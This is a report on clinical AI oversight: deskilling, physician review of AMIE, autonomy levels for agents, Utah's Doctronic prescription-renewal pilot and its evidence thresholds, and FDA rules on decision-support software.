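A reviewer who relies on AI for long enough may lose the skill needed to disagree with it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can mark possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and in the three months after.

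Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without AI, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If loss of skill caused the fall, three months of using AI part of the time was enough to make experienced doctors noticeably worse at unaided work.

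But the study was observational, and other things changed. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or more rushed. The patients also differed between the two periods, and adjusting for characteristics such as age and sex can't remove every difference. The study had no comparison centres that went without AI over the same months, so it can't rule out a general decline in detection. The doctors may also have kept their skill but concentrated less when the AI was off, which would be easier to reverse.

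These objections cast doubt on the size of the effect, but the risk is still plausible. A stronger study would introduce AI at randomly chosen centres and test doctors' unaided detection both there and at the centres without it. Until someone does that, a hospital that counts on clinicians to take over when an agent fails should have them do some of the work unaided and measure how well they do it.

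### AMIE under physician review

Vedadi and colleagues tested a version of AMIE that could interview patients but not give them individual advice. After each chat, it wrote a structured note and a draft message with a diagnosis and next steps. A physician with more than five years' experience then edited both and decided whether to send the message. Actors played the patients in 60 invented cases. Two other groups, one of early-career doctors and one of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, interviewed the same actors under the same restrictions. The reviewing physicians didn't know who had done each interview.

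The reviewers accepted 93.3% of AMIE's messages, with or without edits. Independent physicians rated the overall quality of the reviewed work as good more often for AMIE (68.3%) than for the early-career doctors (35.0%) or the mixed group (43.3%). But the reviewers' edits improved the diagnosis in only four of AMIE's 60 cases and made it worse in 13. They improved the early-career doctors' diagnoses in 12 cases.

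Chance alone would produce some of this contrast, since a very good draft has more room to get worse than better. The reviewers had no training in the task, and the independent physicians may have had different ideas of what a note should contain. Review was more useful elsewhere. The reviewers consistently corrected invented details, and their edits improved the follow-up advice. But the edits tended to make AMIE's choice of tests worse, and the independent physicians judged that 43.3% of its messages had not been edited appropriately.

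Review took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. Reviewing AMIE's work took slightly longer than reviewing the human groups' work, probably because AMIE's notes were longer. The reviewers found the task demanding. A hospital that adopted this arrangement would still need more than half the physician time it needed before.

### AMIE with real patients

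Brodeur and colleagues then tried AMIE with 100 patients who had booked urgent appointments at a Boston primary care clinic between April and November 2025. The patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before their visit, and AMIE told them about possible diagnoses to discuss with their clinician. A physician watched every chat live and could stop it if the patient was in danger or distress, if the conversation might cause harm, or if the patient asked.

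Nobody had to stop a chat. The supervising physician added something three times, once to rule out a possible emergency, once to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. *The Lancet* published the study in October 2026, according to Schaekermann's announcement for Google, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (2026). *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026) reports that, in the published version, physicians corrected or added to as many as six chats.

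Stopping none of 100 chats is compatible with a true stop rate of up to about 3%, which would be far too high for a service with thousands of patients. The study also excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health complaints, where a dangerous conversation is more likely. Because one physician watched one chat at a time, the arrangement saved no physician time. It was a reasonable way to begin testing, but no clinic could afford it as routine care.

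AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first choice was right in 56%. Physicians who didn't know the source rated its diagnoses and the clinicians' as similar in quality, but found the clinicians' treatment plans more practical and better value for money. Most clinicians had seen AMIE's list before the visit, so their opinions weren't independent of it. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so AMIE's suggestions may have influenced the diagnoses that the researchers used to judge it.

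The study had no comparison group, and Google and the hospital ran it together. *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026) announced a larger trial that should be more informative, a randomised comparison with standard care at Included Health, a US provider. The trial was still under way in August 2026, according to Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*. AMIE could not place orders or change a record in either published study, so neither shows how well physicians can supervise an agent that takes such actions.

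### Safeguard or formality?

Medical organisations treat a clinician's approval as the main safeguard. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, said in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that "physicians have to be in the loop". The American College of Physicians holds that AI should support doctors' decisions, not replace them. The argument for this view is that a clinician can examine the patient, phone a relative or another hospital, and be held accountable for the result.

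One objection critics make is that people who approve hundreds of correct actions stop checking them. The mammography experiment supports this, since ten correct suggestions were enough to establish trust that later misled most readers. A nurse interviewed by Mache and colleagues feared that people would stop questioning the system "because it usually works". Vedadi and colleagues' reviewers, however, saw a clinically significant reason to edit 45% of AMIE's messages, though they were in a study and were told to act as if responsible for the patient. None of these experiments followed clinicians who approved an agent's orders every day for months, when review would be most likely to become a formality.

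The other objection is that clinicians who intervene can make a good system's results worse. Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health adviser, and three co-authors argue this in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, a 2026 essay in *JAMA*. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises their evidence. A meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine, found that combining people with AI improved results when the people alone were better than the AI, but gave worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better. A review of 52 clinical studies found that physicians working with AI did not outperform medical AI alone.

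A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Let a be the share of the system's decisions that are right, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and s the share of its right decisions that the reviewer spoils. Review changes the share of right decisions by:

(1 − a) × c − a × s

Suppose a reviewer corrects half of a system's errors but wrongly changes 5% of its correct decisions. If the system is right 90% of the time, the reviewer fixes 5 decisions in every 100 and spoils 4.5, a tiny gain. If it is right 98% of the time, the same reviewer fixes 1 and spoils 4.9. As a system gets more accurate, the reviewer has to overturn a smaller share of its correct decisions for review to help.

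The calculation counts all errors equally, which weakens it as an argument against review. Preventing one fatal overdose can justify dozens of unnecessary blood tests. A reviewer can also do less damage by pausing an action than by replacing it. For example, holding the potassium order for a repeat test would do little harm even if the order were right.

Most of the essay's evidence comes from simulations, as its authors acknowledge, and in written cases the clinician and the AI usually have the same facts, which removes the clinician's main advantage. The authors also have interests in the outcome. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI. Their claim should still be taken seriously, because Vedadi and colleagues, whose system was designed around physician review, found the same pattern in AMIE's diagnoses. Clinicians can also wrongly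 reject good advice, as many did in Penda Health's trial.

Evidence on combining doctors with language models is mixed even without planted errors. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who had GPT-4 with others who had only conventional resources. GPT-4 didn't significantly improve the physicians' reasoning, even though it performed well alone, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes. NEJM Clinician summarises a later trial with 92 physicians and five complex cases, in which the physicians with GPT-4 did significantly better.

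Requiring a clinician's approval is most useful when the clinician has information the system lacks, or when a mistake would be severe and a short delay would do little harm. When both have the same data and the system is already more accurate, a clinician who changes its decisions will probably do more harm than good. A hospital can find out which situation it is in by recording every change reviewers make and having someone else judge whether it was an improvement.

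### Delegated work, retained responsibility

Mache and colleagues interviewed 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany between November 2025 and February 2026 about AI agents that plan and carry out work. Most expected agents to take over some scheduling, documentation and coordination, but didn't expect their own responsibility to shrink accordingly. One physician said, "If something goes wrong, in the end it's still me who is responsible." Physicians spoke more about accountability for bad outcomes, and nurses about having to notice a wrong action and deal with the patient.

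Many also doubted that agents would reduce their workload. "The work doesn't really go away. It just shifts," said one nurse. Mache and colleagues call the new work of monitoring, checking and correcting "second-order workload". It may also be harder to stop when a shift ends, because an agent can keep running. Another nurse expected to keep thinking about what the system was doing and whether to intervene.

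The interviewees volunteered, and they were mostly predicting the effects of systems they had never used, so the study is evidence only of how they expected agents to affect workloads. But the time physicians spent reviewing AMIE's work gives some support to the concern about checking.

The interviewees wanted clear limits on what an agent may do alone, training in how it fails, and a way to intervene when they disagree. A hospital that makes clinicians responsible for an agent's work also has to give them paid time to check it. If a pharmacist needs two minutes to review each potassium order properly and an agent drafts 60 in a shift, the review takes two hours.

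## How much a system may do without a clinician's approval

A hospital that can't spare a pharmacist for two hours a shift to check 60 potassium orders can give the agent less to do or let it place some orders without review. Someone then has to decide which actions need a person's approval and what evidence would justify dropping that requirement.

### Five levels of authority

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes a five-level scale, A0 to A4. The table applies it to the fictional patient with low potassium, failing kidneys and an existing order for 30 mmol.

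| Level | What the system may do | Potassium case |
|---|---|---|
| A0, informational support | Present information | Shows the potassium result, the new kidney result and the colleague's order on one screen |
| A1, advisory decision support | Recommend an action | Advises the doctor to hold the colleague's order and repeat the blood test |
| A2, human-confirmed execution | Prepare an action for a person to release | Prepares the hold and the repeat test, which take effect when the doctor approves them |
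| A3, bounded delegated action | Act alone within set limits | Orders the repeat test itself, and could order potassium for a patient with healthy kidneys, but refers this patient to a doctor |
| A4, adaptive autonomous management | Manage a problem over time and adjust its own plan | Controls the patient's potassium for the whole stay, choosing tests and doses as results arrive |

Liu and Liu emphasize two boundaries. One, the "action-enablement boundary", lies between A1 and A2, where a system begins to prepare actions that other software can carry out. At A1 the doctor has to write the order and may notice a problem while doing so, whereas at A2 a wrong order is one click away from taking effect. Liu and Liu therefore require the approval to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. A doctor who sees only the potassium level and the proposed dose could give explicit approval, but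 it wouldn't be informed.

The "delegation boundary" lies between A2 and A3. Beyond it, the system acts without anyone approving that particular case at the time.

The scale measures how much authority a system has, regardless of its method. The University of Pennsylvania's warfarin rule would count as A3 because it stopped orders by itself, while GRIP-II, the Dutch potassium program, would count as only A1 because a nurse set the pump. Liu and Liu record a system's influence on decisions separately from its level, which is necessary because A1 alone would make GRIP-II seem like a minor aid.

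A level applies to one task and action in one workflow, not to a whole product. The same agent could send messages to doctors at A3 and prepare potassium orders at A2. Hospitals would record these permissions and their conditions in an "automation scope of practice", modelled on the limits on a clinician's work. A separate "autonomy safety case" would set out the remaining risks and the local evidence for each permission. If a condition were no longer met, the system would lose authority. For example, an agent that normally orders potassium at A3 might drop to A2 whenever its connection to the laboratory is down.

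Liu and Liu don't treat A4 as the goal and accept that A1 or A2 may remain the right level for some tasks. They also call for independent tests of whether different people would give the same system the same level. The line between A3 and A4 looks especially open to dispute. An automated insulin pump, for example, could plausibly count as either. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* presents a rival scale, L0 to L5, which also places the most important step, the move from advice to delegated execution, at Level 3.

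### Choosing which cases to delegate

A hospital can also divide the work by case. Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, would let an AI system act alone on cases that meet set criteria and only assist the clinician with the rest. They apply the idea to a tool for histopathology, the examination of tissue under a microscope. For potassium replacement, a hospital might let the agent place an order only if all of the following were true (the thresholds are invented):

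- The potassium level is between 3.0 and 3.4, from a sample less than eight hours old.
- A kidney test from the same day is normal and stable.
- The patient has no other potassium order and has received no potassium in the past day.
- The patient takes no drug that raises potassium.
- The dose is by mouth and no more than 40 mmol.

The fictional patient doesn't meet the criteria on kidney function or the existing order, so the case goes to a doctor. If 40 of the 60 orders in a shift met the criteria, the pharmacist could spend the same two hours on the other 20, with six minutes for each instead of two. This extra time is the main attraction of the approach, since careful review of every routine order is hard to sustain.

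The disadvantage is that nobody looks at the 40 orders that qualify. Nobody reviews the sorting either, and it depends on the data being right. A wrongly recorded kidney result would let a dangerous order go through automatically. Written rules are a safer way to sort the orders than the agent's own judgement, because agents in CliniCARE-Bench were poor at recognising which cases to defer.

The criteria should reflect the consequences of a system's mistakes as well as their frequency. Liu and Liu (2026) argue this in *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care* for AI that acts physically on patients, such as surgical and lifting robots. They say a system must prove its competence, but its authority should also depend on whether people can detect a failure, interrupt it, reverse it or treat its effects, and limit the damage. The same test works for drug orders. If a system orders potassium tablets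 by mistake, a nurse can cancel them until the patient swallows them, a blood test can show that potassium has risen, and a cap on the dose limits the harm. An infusion can raise potassium faster, which leaves less time to notice the mistake.

Baydili and colleagues also want human review to come before irreversible or high-consequence actions, rather than serve as a nominal final check. Thongprayoon and colleagues suggest that agents in kidney care could safely do low-risk work automatically, such as identifying missing tests. By these standards, the repeat blood test is much better suited to delegation than the potassium. The test may reveal an earlier mistake, and if it turns out to be unnecessary, little blood or money is wasted.

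None of these proposals settles how much evidence a system needs before it can act alone. Under the American Medical Association's framework for agentic AI, AI must earn clinical authority through evidence (Bruce, 2026, *AMA*). Utah has had to express that principle in numbers.

### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

Since January 2026, Utah residents have been able to renew some prescriptions through an AI chatbot run by Doctronic, a telehealth company. US law limits prescribing to licensed professionals, but Utah waived its own requirements for the pilot. The federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

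The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* and the state's licensing division. Despite the word "draft", all three parties signed it in October 2025. It runs for 12 months and can be extended once, by up to another 12. Either the Office or the company can end it at any time.

Under the waivers in Schedule A, Doctronic's AI may authorise a pharmacist to renew a Utah resident's existing prescription, and the licensing division will not treat this as unlawful conduct. The division also won't discipline a clinician who is named as the prescriber on a renewal the AI decided, as long as the clinician had no direct contact with the patient. Once prior review ends, a prescription can therefore be renewed in the name of a doctor who has not reviewed it.

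Schedule B is Doctronic's own proposal, which the agreement makes binding. A renewal goes through these steps:

1. The patient proves their identity through an outside service and uploads a photograph of the prescription label or pill bottle.
2. The software reads the drug and dose and matches the name to the patient.
3. It searches Surescripts, a network with records of dispensed drugs, for a newer prescription. If the dose or schedule has changed, a doctor takes over.
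4. The chatbot asks about the condition, the drug's benefits and side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and whether the patient has had any tests that were due.
5. The AI applies clinical guidelines and either sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor.

Although Doctronic calls the system "multi-agent", its steps come in a fixed order, so it looks more like a pipeline with a conversation in the middle than an agent that chooses its own steps. The pilot is unusual for how much authority the system has rather than for how it works.

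That authority has narrow limits. The AI can't start a drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances, which are drugs the law restricts because they can be abused. Patients must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals. The AI must escalate a case that is complex, contains conflicting information or suggests a complication. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor, and pharmacists know which renewals came from the AI.

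Schedule C lists the 192 drugs the AI may renew. The list excludes potassium chloride but includes spironolactone, a heart and blood pressure drug that raises potassium and can raise it to dangerous levels in someone whose kidneys are failing.

Review by doctors becomes lighter in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Review by doctors | Level on Liu and Liu's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives it | A2 |
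| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | A3 |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus quarterly and annual analyses | A3 |

The levels come from applying the scale to the agreement. For the patient, the change from Phase One to Phase Two is larger than the change from Phase Two to Phase Three, even though doctors read every case in both of the first two phases. In Phase Two, the pharmacy may already have dispensed a wrong renewal by the time a doctor sees it.

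### 250 patients or 250 renewals per drug class

Accounts of the Phase One threshold differ. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an article in *JAMA Health Forum*, puts it at the first 250 patients. Medical Economics (2026) reports that physicians review the first 250 decisions in each drug class before the AI may act alone in that class. Deseret News (2026) reports a stricter requirement that the system complete 250 renewals in all nine classes before leaving Phase One.

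The signed agreement supports the first reading. It refers to "the first 250 patients" and then "the next 1,000 patients", with no separate count for each class. The nine classes appear only as labels in the drug list. However, the Office's director can amend the proposal in writing, so the state and Doctronic may have agreed to a higher threshold after signing. The reports of a count by class are too specific to dismiss as a misreading.

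Counting by drug class would require at least 2,250 reviewed renewals instead of decisions for 250 patients. It would also be safer, because most of the 250 patients could be renewing common blood pressure drugs and very few taking a blood thinner.

### The medical board's objections

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had started. On April 20, 2026, eleven of its members wrote to the state asking it to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that each renewal requires a clinical decision about the dose, side effects, new drug interactions and whether the medicine still works (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They warned that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

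The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Division of Professional Licensing and the AI office replied that a licensed physician was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. Several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. The state also invited the board to examine the pilot's data and future proposals.

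The reply was a reasonable answer to the demand for an immediate halt, since doctors still made the decisions in Phase One. It didn't answer the board's main objection, which applies to the later phases. The reply also relied on safety benchmarks, but the signed agreement only lists measures for Phase One, such as how often the AI approves a request and how often physicians agree with it. It doesn't state what results would be good enough to move to the next phase.

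The board's case has a weakness too, because many ordinary renewals don't involve the careful reassessment it described. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 6, 2026) points out that in many clinics a covering clinician works through a queue of requests with little individual review. Most states, including Utah, let pharmacists give an emergency refill based on the dispensing history alone. A fair evaluation would compare Doctronic with these practices as well as with an attentive family doctor.

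### Access to health records

The memorandum mainly discusses the information the AI lacks. Surescripts shows which drugs a pharmacy dispensed, but it doesn't reliably show blood tests, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses, reactions to a single dose, or a hospital letter stopping a drug. The Office concedes that this information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats. It also accepts that emergency doctors who prescribe without full records can at least examine the patient.

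The Office considered three options:

- Option A would require Doctronic to obtain the patient's record from another provider or arrange a free telehealth visit before renewing.
- Option B would require Doctronic to recommend one of these, and to record the reason if the patient declined.
- Option C would leave the pilot unchanged.

The Office recommended B because it expected A to add only a little safety, judged that renewals under B would rest on about as much information as renewals through several existing channels, and valued the data the pilot would produce. It also noted that A would restrict access for people without a regular doctor, who may benefit most from the service. The memorandum cites an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no regular doctor. A rule that blocks unsafe renewals may also leave some patients without a drug they need, and the Office cites an estimate that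 links failure to take prescribed medicine to about 125,000 US deaths a year.

But part of the Office's argument for B is weak. It says records would add little because the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, yet in the same memorandum it proposes blood tests for several drugs on the list. Patients taking the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel would need to have current results on file, answer screening questions about bleeding, and see a physician after about 90 days. Patients taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic, would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. The Office also wanted to remove flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, from the list and to stop the AI from renewing short courses of steroids.

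Like the delegation criteria of Jia and colleagues, these proposals let the AI act only for patients who meet conditions specific to the drug. They are more useful than a general instruction to escalate complex cases. Jaiswal and colleagues explain why in *When an Algorithm Renews a Prescription* (*JAMA Internal Medicine*, August 2026). They found nothing in the public material to show that Doctronic's system could see laboratory results or physicians' notes, and they write that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see" (quoted in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?*, 2026).

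Suppose the fictional patient in the potassium example goes home and asks Doctronic to renew spironolactone. The dispensing record matches the pill bottle. The patient feels well and doesn't know about the kidney result. The renewal would be dangerous even if every step in Schedule B worked correctly.

### The pilot's data so far

After about three months, Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, Doctronic had rated the risk from its disagreements with physicians as ranging from none to "minor-to-moderate". An outside team had found ways to manipulate the system, but the Office judged that the system's safeguards greatly limited the danger to ordinary users. The Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

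On October 22, the Utah radio station KUER and the Utah Investigative Journalism Project published more detailed figures that Doctronic had reported to the state. As Nonalgorithmic summarises them, patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI because of a safety concern. Doctronic reports 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the data for the state.

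The low completion rate is hard to interpret. It may reflect caution, if the AI sent most of the other requests to doctors, but patients may also have given up, failed the identity check or asked for a drug that isn't on the list. Whatever the reason, an AI that completes about a quarter of requests saves far less work than the number of requests suggests.

ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that doctors were still reviewing every renewal in early July and that Doctronic expected to move to full automation soon. If the threshold is 250 completed renewals per class, fewer than 600 renewals by September would be enough for at most two classes to reach it, so most of the pilot would still have been in Phase One. If the agreement's original wording applies, the pilot could already have passed 250 patients.

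### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system handles 250 cases without harming anyone. Its true rate of harm may still be above zero. If the chance of harm in each case is p, and cases are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in n cases is:

(1 − p)^n

The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately:

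p = 3 / n

This is the upper limit of a 95% confidence bound.

| Cases without harm | Harm rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A rate of 1.2% would mean 12 patients harmed in every 1,000, and 0.3% would mean three. These figures show how much harm the evidence could have missed, not how many patients Doctronic's system is estimated to harm. For a service that may renew hundreds of thousands of prescriptions, even 0.3% would be a serious problem if the harm were a major bleed, though it might be acceptable for a mild rash. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, the pilot would need 30,000 cases with no harm. At fewer than 600 cases in nine months, that would take more than 37 years.

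The formula also assumes that somebody would notice any harm. Doctronic must report adverse outcomes it becomes aware of, but a patient who has a bleed may go to a hospital whose staff have never heard of the company. If d is the share of harms that are detected, the bound becomes 3 / (n × d). If one harm in five is detected, 1,000 cases with no detected harm would be compatible with a rate of up to 1.5%.

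Counting different drugs together can also hide a risk. Flecainide is one of about 40 drugs in the cardiovascular class, so 250 clean renewals in that class might include only a few for flecainide, or none. The formula also assumes that the system stays the same. Schedule B provides for regular updates and for feeding clinical outcomes back into the AI's training, and a substantial update would make the earlier record less relevant.

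A more basic limitation of Phase One's clean record is that a doctor could stop each unsafe renewal, so the absence of harm in 250 cases is evidence about the AI and the doctor together. To assess the AI alone, the state has to count the decisions that doctors would have stopped. If the 13 flagged renewals were among the fewer than 600 that the AI completed, the rate of such decisions was at least 2.2%. At that rate, roughly 22 of the next 1,000 renewals would be unsafe and reach pharmacies before a doctor reviewed them. Most might cause no injury, and the system may have improved since January, but this rate is a better guide to Phase Two than the absence of adverse events in Phase One.

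### Why agreement with physicians doesn't measure harm

Doctronic's evidence is mostly that its AI agrees with clinicians. Its proposal to the state cited a study, co-written by the company's founders, of 500 urgent-care consultations. The AI and the clinician had the same leading diagnosis in 81% of cases and compatible treatment plans in 99.2%. The gap between those figures shows how much an agreement rate depends on what the researchers compare. The study also wasn't about long-term prescriptions.

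High agreement is easy to achieve when most requests are straightforward. If doctors would approve 97 of every 100 renewals, a program that approved everything would agree with them 97% of the time and miss all three unsafe ones. Doctronic's system doesn't approve everything, since it refers patients to doctors, but the 97% figure can't distinguish it from a program that does.

Doctors and the AI can also agree and both be wrong. In the spironolactone example, a reviewer who saw only the chatbot's interview and the dispensing record would probably approve the renewal too. The case would count as a success until the patient's potassium rose. Reviewers who see the AI's decision before making their own may be more likely to agree with it. But some disagreements are harmless, such as when a doctor prefers a 30-day supply to a 90-day one.

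Measuring harm requires tracking patients' hospital admissions, blood tests and deaths after the renewal, and comparing them with those of similar patients who renewed in the usual way, including those who ran out of medicine while waiting. The agreement's measures for the first two phases cover approvals, agreement, technical success and escalations. The planned reviews include clinical outcomes only in Phase Three, when doctors read just a sample of cases. It would be safer to start measuring outcomes before giving up prior review.

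### New prescriptions for acne

Utah has since extended the approach to other companies. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI. Legion's pilot covers renewals in mental health care. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the state's new programmes include physical therapy after childbirth.

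Nolla's AI may issue a first prescription for acne, so it has to choose the drug itself. A renewal, by contrast, relies on an earlier clinician's diagnosis and choice of drug. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports that doctors must still review every case Nolla's AI handles.

A state should require more clean cases before it relaxes such review when the worst plausible harm is greater. A wrong acne cream usually does less damage than a wrong blood thinner, and a patient can stop using it. So 250 cases is probably too many for some of Doctronic's drugs and far too few for others.

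A draft law that Utah published on November 24 would define a doctor's review more strictly. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a licensed provider would have to evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before it takes effect, with the power to change or reject it. Checking a sample, checking afterwards, or letting an action proceed unless somebody objects wouldn't qualify, and neither would review by a clinician with too little time or information to judge the case. By that definition, Doctronic's renewals would lose meaningful review as soon as the pilot left Phase One. The draft would still allow such systems, but only under a temporary agreement with the state like the one Doctronic signed.

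## Regulation and responsibility when software acts

Utah could waive its own licensing rules for Doctronic's chatbot, but not federal law on medical devices. Under that law, software intended to diagnose or treat disease can count as a medical device. Its manufacturer must then meet Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requirements and often needs the agency's permission to sell it. Much decision support avoids these requirements under an exemption Congress wrote for software that advises a professional.

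### The four conditions for exemption

The exemption dates from the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's guidance on the subject, exempt software must meet all four of these conditions:

1. It doesn't process medical images, raw signals from laboratory instruments or patterns of repeated measurements.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as test results, symptoms or treatment guidelines.
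3. It supports a health care professional, or makes recommendations to one, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

Software that turns an instrument's electrical reading into a potassium level is a device, but software that uses the finished result, such as 4.0 mmol/L in the patient's record, can be exempt. The FDA treats a single glucose test as medical information and the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern, and it acknowledges that many cases fall between the two.

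Independent review is the hardest condition for AI to meet. The FDA recommends that a product identify its intended users and patients, the data it needs, and how its developers built and tested it. The product should also show the relevant facts for each patient and point out missing or unexpected data. The FDA considers the condition unmet if the decision is urgent, because the professional probably won't have time to check. It also considers the software's level of automation, citing automation bias.

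This condition concerns whether the software is designed to allow review, so a product's exemption is not evidence that clinicians actually review its advice. A well-explained dose recommendation could qualify even if staff followed it almost every time, as nurses did with the Dutch potassium program GRIP-II.

Software that advises patients or their carers does not qualify for the exemption, though the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some of these products.

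### The January 2026 guidance

According to the law firm Covington (2026), critics of the FDA's 2022 guidance, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, thought it added restrictions that Congress had not written. The FDA replaced the guidance on January 6, 2026, and reissued the new version on January 29 to remove a leftover reference to urgent decisions.

The most important change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA still holds that a list of treatment options is legally a "recommendation" but a specific treatment instruction is not. However, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other condition, the agency now doesn't intend to enforce the device requirements, a policy called enforcement discretion. The software is still legally a device, and the FDA could change its policy without a new law because the guidance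 isn't binding.

The FDA illustrates the limits of this leniency with pairs of similar products:

| The FDA doesn't intend to enforce | The FDA still oversees |
|---|---|
| Recommends one antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Does the same but also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| Predicts a patient's future risk of heart attack or similar events | Predicts that risk for the next 24 hours |
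| Chooses a care pathway for chronic back pain | Chooses a pathway for back pain after an injury, where treatment may be urgent |

The second pair could use almost the same formula. The regulatory treatment differs because a doctor has time to question a long-term prediction.

The National Law Review notes that the guidance doesn't explain how the FDA will judge whether only one option is appropriate. The earlier potassium rule, for example, would recommend 30 mmol as the only option even for the fictional patient, for whom that dose is dangerous. The FDA's leniency therefore depends on a clinical judgement that the software may have got wrong.

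The other change concerns urgency. In the March 2026 FDA webinar *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, Faruq and Deoras (2026) explained that urgency no longer counts against software under the recommendation condition but still does under the independent review condition. Since software must meet all four conditions, the change probably makes little practical difference.

### Applying the conditions to alerts and agents

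| System | Exempt? | Whose conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Drug-interaction alert | Yes, if the prescriber can review its basis | The FDA's |
| Sepsis alert | No | The FDA's |
| Agent that drafts a potassium order | Uncertain | Inference from the guidance |
| Agent that places the order itself | Almost certainly not | Inference from the guidance |

The FDA's examples of exempt software include drug-interaction alerts, warnings about redundant test orders, and a flag for low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug. The agency suggests linking the interaction alerts to an up-to-date source. None of the four conditions for exemption requires hand-written rules, so a system that uses AI can also qualify.

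Software is a device if it analyses a patient's data to detect a life-threatening condition, such as sepsis, and alerts a professional. The FDA considers such an alert a specific, time-critical output, so the software fails both the recommendation and independent-review conditions. The FDA doesn't name any product, but its description appears to fit both Epic's sepsis model and TREWS.

The guidance doesn't discuss AI agents. The closest example to the potassium case is software that reads a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and recommends several options for intravenous fluids. The FDA treats this software as exempt, and is also lenient towards some software that drafts a treatment plan for a professional to revise and finalise. These examples suggest that an agent could draft an order without meeting device requirements.

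But a finished order for 30 mmol is one specific output, and it takes effect with just a click. An agent also chooses which data to read as it works, so its developer can't fully list them in advance. To support independent review, the agent would have to show what it read, what it couldn't find and why it chose the dose. A draft that showed only the potassium level and the dose would probably fail this condition.

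If the agent places the order itself, there is no recommendation for a professional to review, so the exemption does not apply. The agent would probably meet the general definition of a device, because choosing a drug dose is treatment.

The law applies to each function separately. Faruq and Deoras note that the Cures Act also excludes software for a health facility's administrative support. If an agent books appointments and orders potassium, the booking could therefore fall outside the device rules and the ordering inside them. Liu and Liu's scale of authority also applies to one task at a time, so a hospital could use the same list of functions to check which ones fall under the device rules and to rate the agent's authority over each.

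### The FDA and AI prescribing in Utah

The FDA has not acted against Doctronic. Reason's *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win* (2026) attributes this largely to the fact that states, not the FDA, regulate the practice of medicine.

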